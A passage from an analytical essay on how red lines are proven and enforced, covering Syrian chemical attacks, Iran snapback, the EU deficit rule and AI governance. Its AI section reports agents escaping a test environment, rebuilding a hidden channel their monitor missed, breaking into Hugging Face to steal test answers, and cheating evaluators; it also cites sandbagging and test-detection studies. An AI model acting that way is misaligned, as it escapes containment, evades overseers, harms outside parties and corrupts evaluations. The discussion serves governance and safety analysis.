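A firm government answers 90 percent of the crossings of a precise line and 70 percent of the crossings of a vague one. A hollow government answers 10 percent and 4 percent. Because the precise lines that targets cross are mostly drawn by hollow governments, governments overall answered 23 percent of crossings of precise lines and 37 percent of crossings of vague ones. A historian who looked only at these totals would wrongly conclude that precision weakens enforcement.

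Governments also choose where to be precise, and this can bias the record in either direction. A government that already intends to respond loses little by stating the line exactly, which would make precision seem to improve enforcement more than it does. But a government may also draw a precise line because it expects no one to approach it. Kennedy admitted on the recording that few people in the room had thought Khrushchev would put such missiles in Cuba. His remark suggests that he would have drawn a more permissive line if he had expected them, and there might then have been no crossing or crisis.

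Researchers can reduce the problem by studying red lines that held as well as those that were crossed. Possible examples include Iran's uranium stock in 2012 and 2013, NATO's refusal to impose a no-fly zone and the untouched depots in Poland. In each case, the line was clear and the target stopped short of it, but the target also had other reasons to stop. Lines that held are the hardest to count, but they are a large part of why Altman and Powers, who warn about adversaries who ignore red lines, don't think governments should abandon them.

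## Proving that a limit has been crossed, and by whom

However precisely a red line is worded, someone still has to prove that the forbidden act took place and who committed it. North Korea announced its nuclear test in 2006, so others did not have to prove either point. Syria denied every gas attack by its forces, and investigators took between 26 days and almost five years to publish findings on the main ones. Governments caused much of the delay because they decided what the investigators could ask, where they could go and how long they could continue.

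### Who could name the culprit in Syria

In March 2013 the Syrian government asked the United Nations to investigate a gas attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed a mission led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström. The mission had authority to determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. Syria and the UN argued for months over which sites the team could visit, so it did not reach Damascus until 18 August, three days before the attack on the city's Ghouta suburbs. The inspectors entered those suburbs on 26 August.

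The UN inspectors reported on 16 September that they had "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets carrying sarin. They had found traces of it in the soil, on rocket fragments and in most of the blood samples they took from survivors. Their report named no culprit, but an appendix gave the directions from which two of the rockets had come. Human Rights Watch plotted these directions on a map and found that they met at a Republican Guard base more than nine kilometres away. Two American weapons analysts, Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol, then calculated that the larger type of rocket could fly only about two kilometres. This ruled out the base as the source of those rockets, but not government positions closer to the suburbs that were hit. Since no official body had the authority to weigh this evidence, outsiders argued about it in newspapers and on blogs. Putin had already written that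 the rebels were to blame, and a Russian deputy foreign minister called the UN report one-sided.

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together and which could name those responsible. It took up nine cases and by October 2016 had reached a conclusion in four: the three chlorine bombings and one mustard gas attack described earlier. Hersman (2016), in *Chemical Weapons*, praised the Mechanism as innovative but noted that any consequences still depended on the Security Council.

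In its most important finding, in October 2017, the Mechanism said it was confident that the Syrian government had released the sarin at Khan Shaykhun. Part of the evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched an ingredient from Syria's own stockpile, which the OPCW had sampled while removing it. The disarmament deal had thus given investigators samples to compare with the sarin used in later attacks.

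Russia objected that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun, which they considered too dangerous, and had taken no samples at the airbase. It also pointed out that hospitals had recorded 57 patients as arriving before the attack, a discrepancy the Mechanism itself had reported. The investigators couldn't tell whether someone had staged these cases or overworked staff had written down the wrong times, but they did not think the discrepancy outweighed the other evidence. Russia's objections were reasonable, but it had vetoed the renewal of the Mechanism's mandate two days before the report appeared, so that veto can't have been a reaction to weaknesses in the report. Russia cast two more vetoes in November, and the mandate lapsed.

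Britain and its allies then turned to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. Its members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let its staff identify perpetrators. Russia argued that only the Security Council could do this, and Assad's government refused to let the new Investigation and Identification Team into Syria. The team relied on samples, videos, satellite images and interviews, and named culprits when it had "reasonable grounds" to believe they were guilty, a lower standard than criminal courts use.

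| Attack | Investigators | Finding | Time from attack to finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 | UN mission | Sarin; no authority to name a culprit | 26 days |
| Talmenes, April 2014 | Joint Investigative Mechanism | Chlorine, dropped by Syrian forces | 28 months |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Joint Investigative Mechanism | Sarin, released by the Syrian government | Almost 7 months |
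| Ltamenah, March 2017 | OPCW team | Sarin and chlorine, dropped by the Syrian air force | 3 years |
| Douma, April 2018 | OPCW team | Chlorine, dropped by the Syrian air force | 4 years 9 months |

The dispute over Douma was the most damaging because some of it came from inside the OPCW. In a paper leaked in 2019, one of its inspectors argued that the gas cylinders had probably been placed by hand. Russia arranged for him to address an informal meeting of Security Council members. The OPCW replied that he had played a minor part in the investigation and hadn't seen all the evidence, but by then people who wanted to doubt the finding could cite an expert.

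None of these findings triggered an air strike. The American and allied strikes of 2017 and 2018 came within a week of the gas attacks, and the governments that launched them relied on their own intelligence. The 2018 strikes came on the day OPCW inspectors arrived in Damascus. The official findings mattered for slower measures, such as Syria's suspension from the OPCW, which followed from the report on Ltamenah. The findings have also held up well, and the bombs found in May 2026 support them.

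### How much proof a state needs

A government that responds before the investigators report may punish the wrong party, and one that waits may let a real crossing go unanswered. Suppose that responding to a crossing that never happened would do a state harm C, and that ignoring a real one would do it harm L. If p is the probability that the crossing happened, responding carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × C and doing nothing carries one of p × L. Responding is the better choice when

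p > C/(C + L)

If wrongly holding back would do nine times as much harm as wrongly responding (L = 9, C = 1), the state should respond once it is more than 10 percent sure. With the values reversed, it should wait until it is more than 90 percent sure. If one ally holds the first set of values and another holds the second, they can read the same file and both put the probability at 60 percent, yet the first will want to respond and the second won't, even though neither has misread the evidence.

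In August 2013, many British members of parliament were wary of responding wrongly to the chemical attack on Ghouta, in Syria, because Britain had gone to war ten years earlier over Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist. Prime Minister David Cameron told them that nobody could be completely certain who was responsible for the attack and that they had to make a judgment. The opposition Labour Party wanted "compelling evidence" first.

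Allies can also disagree about p because they start from different beliefs. Suppose new evidence is nine times as likely to appear if the accused is guilty as if he is innocent. A government that had put the probability of guilt at 50 percent should now put it at 90 percent, and one that had put it at 10 percent should now put it at 50 percent. More evidence will eventually bring their estimates together, but they may have to decide before it arrives.

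L should include only the harm that the response would prevent. If an air strike could prevent just a third of the loss in the first example, L falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold rises from 10 to 25 percent. In 2013, the Pentagon's low estimate of what a strike could achieve was therefore also a reason to demand better proof, at least before a strike.

C, the harm a response does if no violation occurred, also depends on the response chosen. With L at 9, an attack with a C of 9 requires more than 50 percent confidence that the violation happened. Asking for an inspection might have a C of only 0.1, and would be justified at just over 1 percent. Governments that can't agree on a punishment may therefore still agree to send inspectors, whose findings could raise the more reluctant governments' confidence above their own thresholds.

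The formula also lets governments that don't want to act hide their reluctance by claiming to have a high threshold. One partial remedy is to ask each member of a group, before any crossing, what evidence would satisfy it. It is then easier to recognise a government that keeps asking for more after receiving the evidence it specified.

### How OpenAI's agents came to light

In July 2026 an AI system committed an act close to several of the proposed limits, and investigators had to work out whose system it was. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, announced that an AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure without a human directing it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but the company found no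 tampering with the models it offers to the public. It did not know which model was responsible, but thought someone might have bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used one that anyone can download. The Decoder reported that the company had contacted the FBI before the source became known.

The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which had not known this either. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, trying to steal the answers to their test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, dates the start of the escape to about 9 July and the attack to 11–13 July.

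OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about something else that agents had done inside OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report, it had found stolen credentials, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. The next day OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the source.

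Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and the public learned its source ten days after the break-in began. No investigation in Syria named a culprit nearly as quickly. But the speed depended on OpenAI looking into its own alert and admitting what it found. If an anonymous user had run a downloadable model on rented computers, Hugging Face might still be trying to identify the source.

Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* draws on an August talk in which two OpenAI employees described how agents in separate test runs had begun to share information through an unauthorised channel. OpenAI's monitoring system was meant to catch such behaviour but missed it, and the company learned of it after about two months because of an unrelated outage. OpenAI closed the channel, but the agents rebuilt it within two days and later used it in the attack.

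Outsiders have examined only part of this. Three researchers, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. According to Redwood Research, they concentrated on 7–13 July and did not cover the earlier episodes in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation of the incident, or its plans to prevent another. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

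Governments mostly asked questions and proposed laws, and none of the steps described here was a penalty. On 23 July a White House official said that President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to The News International's *White House tracks OpenAI breach as lawmakers push emergency 'AI kill switch'* (2026). Six members of the House of Representatives from both parties proposed compulsory security audits of the most powerful models. Another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require some developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. Its sponsors cited the incident, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh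 Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". Alabama also began an investigation, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

In early August the White House invited the leading developers to discuss cybersecurity tests that would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Trump had ordered the tests in June, so they were not a response to the incident. The measures and pass marks appear to be classified. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *출시 전 30일간 검증"…백악관, AI기업과 '해킹 방지' 방안 비공개 논의*, adds that Anthropic had reviewed its models' past behaviour and found that they had entered three companies' systems without permission.

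Both companies in the July case are based in the United States, so no foreign government had to decide whether to respond. A second case crossed a border. On 23 September, the day the Security Council discussed AI, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports.

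### Which limit would they have crossed?

The agents escaped from their test environment. In September, two months later, Volker Türk named this kind of escape as one sign that an AI is too powerful. Whether the agents' escape also crossed the limits that campaigners and scientists had proposed earlier depends on how those limits were worded.

The Beijing scientists' limit on cyberattacks is the closest match because no human directed the individual steps, but that limit concerns seriously damaging attacks. The intruder reached private data and credentials, and Hugging Face had to rebuild parts of its systems, but nobody was hurt. OpenAI could argue that this damage was not serious. Its accusers could reply that the limit covers what a system is able to do, and that agents with this much access could have done far more harm if they had been pursuing something other than test answers.

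The limit on self-replication is a weaker match, since OpenAI described its agents stealing data and credentials, not copying themselves to another company's computers. The limit on systems that people can't shut down is harder to apply. OpenAI did stop the tests once it understood what was happening, and it reported that most of the models concerned had been shut down by 23 July. But the agents had been outside their permitted environment for about ten days before the alert, and an operator can't stop something it hasn't noticed. Governments could spend the first weeks of a dispute arguing over whether people had "lost control" during those ten days.

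American state laws would have run into the same difficulty. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury, and did not apply. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

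Arnold and Llerena think the test condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. They find deception harder to judge, since the agents may have just been using every available means to find the answers. When they wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. By September, the UN's scientific panel on AI had reported that agents in OpenAI's training and tests had cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. In July, a developer deciding whether it had to file a report would have needed findings from the investigation that the report was supposed to start.

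Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because an intrusion that did limited damage falls far short of mass injury. This condition also requires a judgment about probability, whereas the others in the law are events.

Intent would also have been disputed. OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, which makes the episode sound like too much diligence. The UN panel saw agents pursuing goals that conflicted with what people wanted. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the emphasis on the model's goals and blame a failure of corporate oversight. They worry that this emphasis will turn a question of liability into a technical problem.

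These views are compatible, since a company can fail to contain a model that has acquired bad goals, but they imply different culprits. The model's behaviour would trigger a rule against AI systems that attack others, while the company's would trigger a rule against inadequate containment. To support a response by one state against another, investigators would also need to link the company's conduct to the state, because a state is not usually responsible in international law for what a private company does unless it directed the conduct or adopted it as its own. An agreement could avoid this problem by making each government answerable for the developers on its territory.

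### Acts, estimates and tests

The break-in left plenty to examine, even if its meaning was open to dispute. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and separated the real damage from decoys. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran a model on its own computers. The match between the two sets of stolen credentials was about as strong as the match between the sarin at Khan Shaykhun and Syria's stockpile. But digital records are easier to delete or forge than contaminated soil, and companies own most of them.

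No comparable evidence could have shown that OpenAI's models exceeded a probability ceiling. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. An assessor who had put the annual risk at 1 in 20,000 would have had to decide whether one break-in to get test answers justified doubling that figure to reach a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The logs could inform that judgment, but two assessors who agreed on every event in them could still disagree about the risk, as they did before the incident.

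The formula for the standard of proof also helps explain why governments would disagree about the ceiling. Let C be the cost of stopping a system that would have proved harmless, and L the loss from a catastrophe that stopping it would have prevented. If L is 9,999 times C, a government should stop the system once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 10,000. If a second government's own companies would bear the losses, and C is a hundred times as large for it, that government should wait until the chance is about 1 in 100. A treaty with a single ceiling at the lower figure would oblige the second government to act at a much lower probability than it would choose. That government would have a strong incentive to dispute the risk estimate, because disputing a treaty it had signed would look worse.

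Limits on what a system can do fall between limits on acts and limits on estimates in how easily a breach can be proved. A test produces a record that others can check, but the result may not reflect how the system behaves outside the test. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test. The model's score fell from 99 to 34 percent when it had read that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored above 50 percent. In 2025 Joe Needham and four colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could often tell tests from real use. Given one conversation of each kind, it would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Both models are now much less capable than the best ones.

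Suppose a model would do something forbidden in 10 percent of real tasks but never does it when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, it has almost no chance of getting through 100 of them without a forbidden act. If it recognises 80 percent of them, the chance is 13 percent. If it recognises 99 percent, the chance is about 90 percent, and inspectors learn very little from a clean result.

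Test scores can also be too high if models cheat. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a high score by theft. If OpenAI hadn't noticed, it might have recorded their success as skill at solving the test, when they had shown a different and more alarming skill that the test wasn't designed to measure.

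Testers have some remedies. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in the OpenAI investigation, and several colleagues showed in 2024 that a little extra training on good answers could often bring out abilities that researchers had trained a model to hide. Testers can also make their tasks more like real work, or look at records of real use. All of these require more than a user's access to the model, because inspectors would need to retrain it or read its internal records. A developer with valuable secrets won't want a foreign government's experts doing either.

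### What reporting, inspection and a standing body could change

Reporting would help most where a crossing has no outside victim. Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate a break-in, but nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed the agents' earlier communications. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, including those in unreleased models, without waiting for serious harm. Much of European law has the same gap as American law. Küsters explains that the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, which is when developers run their most dangerous tests.

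If reporting an incident can lead to punishment, developers may stop looking for incidents to report. Tim Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school, quoted by UVA Darden, warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary disclosure. The size of the problem depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a developer faces a penalty of 10 for an incident and sees a 30 percent chance that outsiders will discover it. The developer gains by hiding the incident unless concealment carries an extra penalty of more than 23. If reporting the incident lowers the penalty to 5, an extra penalty of about 7 for concealment is enough to deter hiding it. Leniency for developers who report incidents makes the rule much easier to enforce, but it weakens the punishment for crossing the red line.

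Covino and colleagues want AI agents that interact with critical infrastructure to carry identifiers that outsiders can verify. They also want model and cloud companies to exchange warnings. Identifiers would not help identify someone running a stolen or downloaded model with the identifier removed, but they could still narrow the search by ruling out the agents that carry them. The United States and China could use the incident channel they agreed on in September to send warnings to each other.

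Inspectors are useful only if they can get in while the evidence is fresh. Sellström's team was already in Damascus when the rockets hit Ghouta, which is the main reason it could report within a month. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection on another's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Yet no member used this power in the Convention's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection accuses another of cheating, and it will look foolish or malicious if the inspectors find nothing. Routine visits to AI laboratories would avoid this problem because they don't require an accusation. They would also show inspectors what normal operations look like, which would give them a baseline for judging later incidents, much as the removal of Syria's stockpile gave chemists a sample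 for comparison.

A standing technical body could preserve such records and keep its experts together between incidents. The UN already has part of one in its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and according to its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel published its account of the July incident within two months of OpenAI's admission. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a good argument for collecting the records in one place.

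However, the panel can't demand documents or enter a laboratory. It relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and published research. Its mandate excludes military AI and doesn't allow it to recommend what governments should do. Tucker and colleagues also object that its working methods are opaque. To make it an investigative body, governments would have to give it access to models and records, and a mandate to name those responsible. Küsters recommends following the precedent of aviation, where independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as commercial ones.

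The history of the Joint Investigative Mechanism suggests that an AI inspectorate should not need the Security Council to renew its mandate. The OPCW's members could replace the Mechanism because they had a treaty, a staff and a voting rule without vetoes, but they could not get the new team into Syria until the government there changed. The inspectorate would also depend for access on the countries that host the leading laboratories. Most of the records inspectors would want to see are in the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

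## Deciding on a collective response and carrying it out

Even an inspectorate with full access can only report its findings, and governments must then act on them. According to a third view of AI limits, this step matters most, and whether the limit is a ban or a probability ceiling matters less than who must act after it is crossed and what happens if they do nothing.

As evidence of sarin use emerged in Syria, World Politics Review's *Without Consensus, U.S. Red Lines Can't Force Action* argued that red lines work best when a state has already committed itself to act. It gave Cold War Berlin and the inter-Korean border as examples. American troops stood in the way of an attack in both places, so the United States would have been at war before anyone could debate whether to respond. Both lines were also marked on the ground and hard to cross by mistake, so the examples don't show that commitment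 works without clarity. Still, Syria faced a clear rule after 2013 without any such commitment to enforce it.

### Why a group hesitates

A *collective response* is one that several states must decide on or carry out together, which gives each of them a reason to leave the work to the others. Suppose ten states agree to cut off trade with a violator, and the cut-off works only if at least seven join. Each state that joins loses 1 unit, and if the cut-off works, all ten gain 3 units, including those that stayed out. A state that expects exactly six others to join does better by joining, since it gains 2 units overall instead of nothing. If it expects seven others to join, it does better by staying out, since it gains 3 units instead of 2. If it expects only three others, it would lose 1 unit by joining and gain nothing. The response can therefore fail because states expect enough others to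 join without them, or because they expect too few to join.

The second problem is easier to solve. Each state can promise to join once six others have promised the same, so that nobody has to act alone. Members can also discourage free riding by reserving some benefit for those who take part. The economist William Nordhaus proposed this for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015), and his model suggested that small tariffs on outsiders could hold a large coalition together. The Beijing scientists' proposal to admit a country's AI to world markets only after an audit works in a similar way. But a club works only if the violator can't do without its market, and the most likely violators of an AI limit include the world's two largest economies.

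Advanced chips are a partial exception, because very few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. The United States and a handful of partners could impose a cut-off without waiting for seven volunteers out of ten. The partners could hardly impose one on the United States, though, and the group has already used much of this penalty on China. Ng (2026) describes new friction over American chip restrictions at the leaders' November meeting in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A Chinese developer that already can't buy the best chips has less to lose by crossing a line, and would want to know whether complying would let it buy them.

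### When the accused has a vote

Only the UN Security Council can lawfully order every state to impose sanctions, and its permanent members can veto action against themselves. A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, eleven members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion, but Russia cast the only vote against and vetoed it.

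A state with an ally among the Security Council's permanent members is almost as well protected from collective measures as a permanent member. Resolution 2118 banned Syria from using chemical weapons but left the choice of measures for a violation to a later vote. This allowed Russia and China to veto sanctions over chlorine attacks in 2017, although the draft had the nine votes it needed, the ban had no exceptions, and the Council's own investigators had found the Syrian government responsible.

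The European Union's deficit rule set a numerical limit that officials could measure, and the accused government could not vote on its own case, so the rule might be expected to do better. Governments had agreed to keep their budget deficits to 3 percent of national output, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, checked the figures. If a country that used the euro exceeded the limit and did too little about it, finance ministers could order it to take specific steps and eventually require a deposit of up to 0.5 percent of its output, which could become a fine.

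By November 2003 France and Germany were both over the EU's deficit limit for the second year running, and neither disputed it. The Commission asked the ministers to move to the last stage before sanctions. Only the twelve euro countries could vote on this step, excluding the accused country, and a decision needed two-thirds of the weighted votes. France and Germany had 10 votes each, so excluding either left 60, and 21 were enough to block a decision. Italy also had 10, so Italy and whichever of the two could vote needed just one more ally.

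On 25 November the Commission's proposals failed to get enough votes. Over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain, the ministers put the procedure on hold in return for promises to get below 3 percent by 2005. The following July the European Court of Justice annulled the decision to put the procedure on hold, but held that it could not annul the ministers' failure to reach a majority. The ministers could therefore still let the procedure stall, though they could not replace it with one of their own.

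The form of the deficit limit probably contributed to its failure, although supporters of the third view can fairly point out that a chemical weapons ban failed at the same stage as this measured ceiling. Little changes when a deficit passes 3 percent, and a year before the vote the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, had called the pact that enforced the rule "stupid" because it was so rigid. Ministers who thought the limit was arbitrary had less reason to quarrel with France and Germany over it.

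In 2011 the EU reversed the voting rule on fines for euro countries, so that a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. In 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits, and the Commission proposed fines of zero. That spring the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had explained France's lenient treatment by saying "because it is France". The new rule had made it harder for ministers to stop a penalty, so governments appealed to the Commission instead.

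No country had paid a fine for the size of its deficit by the time the EU rewrote its budget rules in 2024. But in 2015 ministers fined Spain nearly 19 million euros because officials in one of its regions had misreported their figures. The sum was trivial for a national budget, and misreporting, unlike a deficit, is hard to defend as sound economic policy. This gives some support to tying a collective response on AI to a missing or dishonest report, at least while the penalties are small.

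### Sanctions that return unless the Council stops them

An *automatic response* takes effect after a trigger unless states agree to stop it. The best-known example is the procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran that diplomats called snapback. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance by another. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, but Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions because it didn't require a vote.

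Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a participating state could trigger the return of UN sanctions by filing a complaint, without first proving a violation to the rest of the Security Council. The United States tried this in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members thought it was no longer entitled to complain and continued to treat the sanctions as lifted. Even a response that needs no vote depends on other states accepting that the trigger was valid.

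Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, so the automatic part of the response began six years after Iran crossed the line. The three governments acted when they did mainly because the right to complain would expire on 18 October and Russia was to chair the Council that month. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran agreed with the IAEA on a procedure for resuming inspections, but the Europeans did not think it went far enough.

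South Korea, which chaired the Council in September, put the resolution to keep sanctions lifted to a vote on the 19th. Four members voted for it, nine voted against, and two abstained. On the 26th, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned the next evening, New York time. They covered arms, missile technology and the assets of listed people and companies, and they again barred Iran from enriching uranium.

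Russia and China refused to recognise the restored UN sanctions. They argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes and had broken their own commitments, and in October they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. The EU and Britain restored their own sanctions within days, Japan followed the UN measures, and Turkey froze the assets of listed Iranians. But Russia and China opposed reviving the committee and expert panel that had once monitored compliance, and neither body had resumed work by the end of 2025. China had been buying most of Iran's exported oil, a trade the UN sanctions had never forbidden.

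Iran didn't return to compliance either. It had warned that it would drop the September arrangement with the inspectors if sanctions returned, and it formally did so in November. Yet the refusal to enforce did not reflect disagreement about the aim. A year later China and the United States both said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

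| Design | Trigger | Who had to act | If they didn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 2118 on Syria | Non-compliance, including any use of chemical weapons | Nine Council members, with no veto | No measures | Sanctions vetoed in 2017 |
| EU deficit rule, 2003 | A measured deficit above 3 percent and too little action to correct it | Two-thirds of the ministers' weighted votes | Procedure stalled | No order or fine |
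| Iran snapback | One participant's complaint | Those who wanted to prevent sanctions | Sanctions returned after 30 days | Restored in 2025; Russia and China ignored them |

Hypothetical numbers illustrate how much it matters whether a response needs approval or goes ahead by default. Suppose five states decide on a response, and each has a 40 percent chance of wanting to block it, independently of the others. If all five must approve the response, it goes ahead 8 percent of the time. If it goes ahead unless all five agree to stop it, it does so 99 percent of the time. With the other figures unchanged from the earlier starting case, switching from the first rule to the second raises the violator's expected loss from about 0.2 times its gain to nearly 3 times.

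But the states that wanted to block the response may also refuse to carry it out, and one of them may be the violator's main trading partner. If their refusal cuts the punishment from four times the gain to an amount equal to the gain, the expected loss drops to 0.7 times the gain, and crossing the line pays again. Snapback solved the problem of getting a decision, but it could not make Russia and China reduce their trade.

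### The Security Council takes up AI

France, which chaired the Security Council in September 2026, called a meeting on AI for 23 September. It argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. The meeting was a briefing, so members did not have to vote. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022.

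尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules and build a global mechanism for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls and international dialogue to proceed by consensus. China's ambassador asked for more cooperation and equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described the United States as rejecting international controls and China as calling for shared governance.

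China sounds more open to a collective response than the United States does, but calling for governance is easier than accepting a penalty. A few days later, a foreign ministry spokesman again called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). If the UN's response had to come from the Security Council, China, the United States or Russia could veto it, and under a consensus rule any country could block it.

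The invited experts asked for more modest measures. Xinhua reported that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman wanted incidents reported and classified quickly, with secure channels for warnings. These measures would help states learn that a red line had been crossed, but they would not oblige any state to respond.

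Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that António Guterres asked in November for a framework within a year and warned that keeping humanity in control of AI requires international oversight. A secretary-general can't enforce such a deadline, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press for it.

### A channel without an alert threshold

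The United States and China moved faster in direct talks than in the Council. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 24 September, before the leaders' summit in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, in a statement carried by Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to his Justice Department. By 26 September the two governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next round due by November.

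Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In October, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, set out these gaps in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* and said the November round should discuss what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The two sides would also need to settle which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and what consequences a government would face for failing to report one.

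Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let the American and Chinese governments quickly notify each other of a serious incident. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering it, and a similar break-in at a Chinese laboratory would look much like American espionage.

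Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that minimum guardrails would be good but that he and Xi had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI risks and for keeping the technology under human control, but it names no mechanism for doing so.

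It is less clear whether the officials' dialogue took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. The governments also had not published an alert threshold or a required follow-up. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

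A hotline can be useful without a list of punishments. The one that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 had none, and its purpose was to prevent misunderstandings. But if the AI channel is ever to support a red line, the two governments will have to agree at least on which incidents each must report to the other, because an incident that a government may keep to itself can't serve as a trigger.

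### Two proposals that name a response

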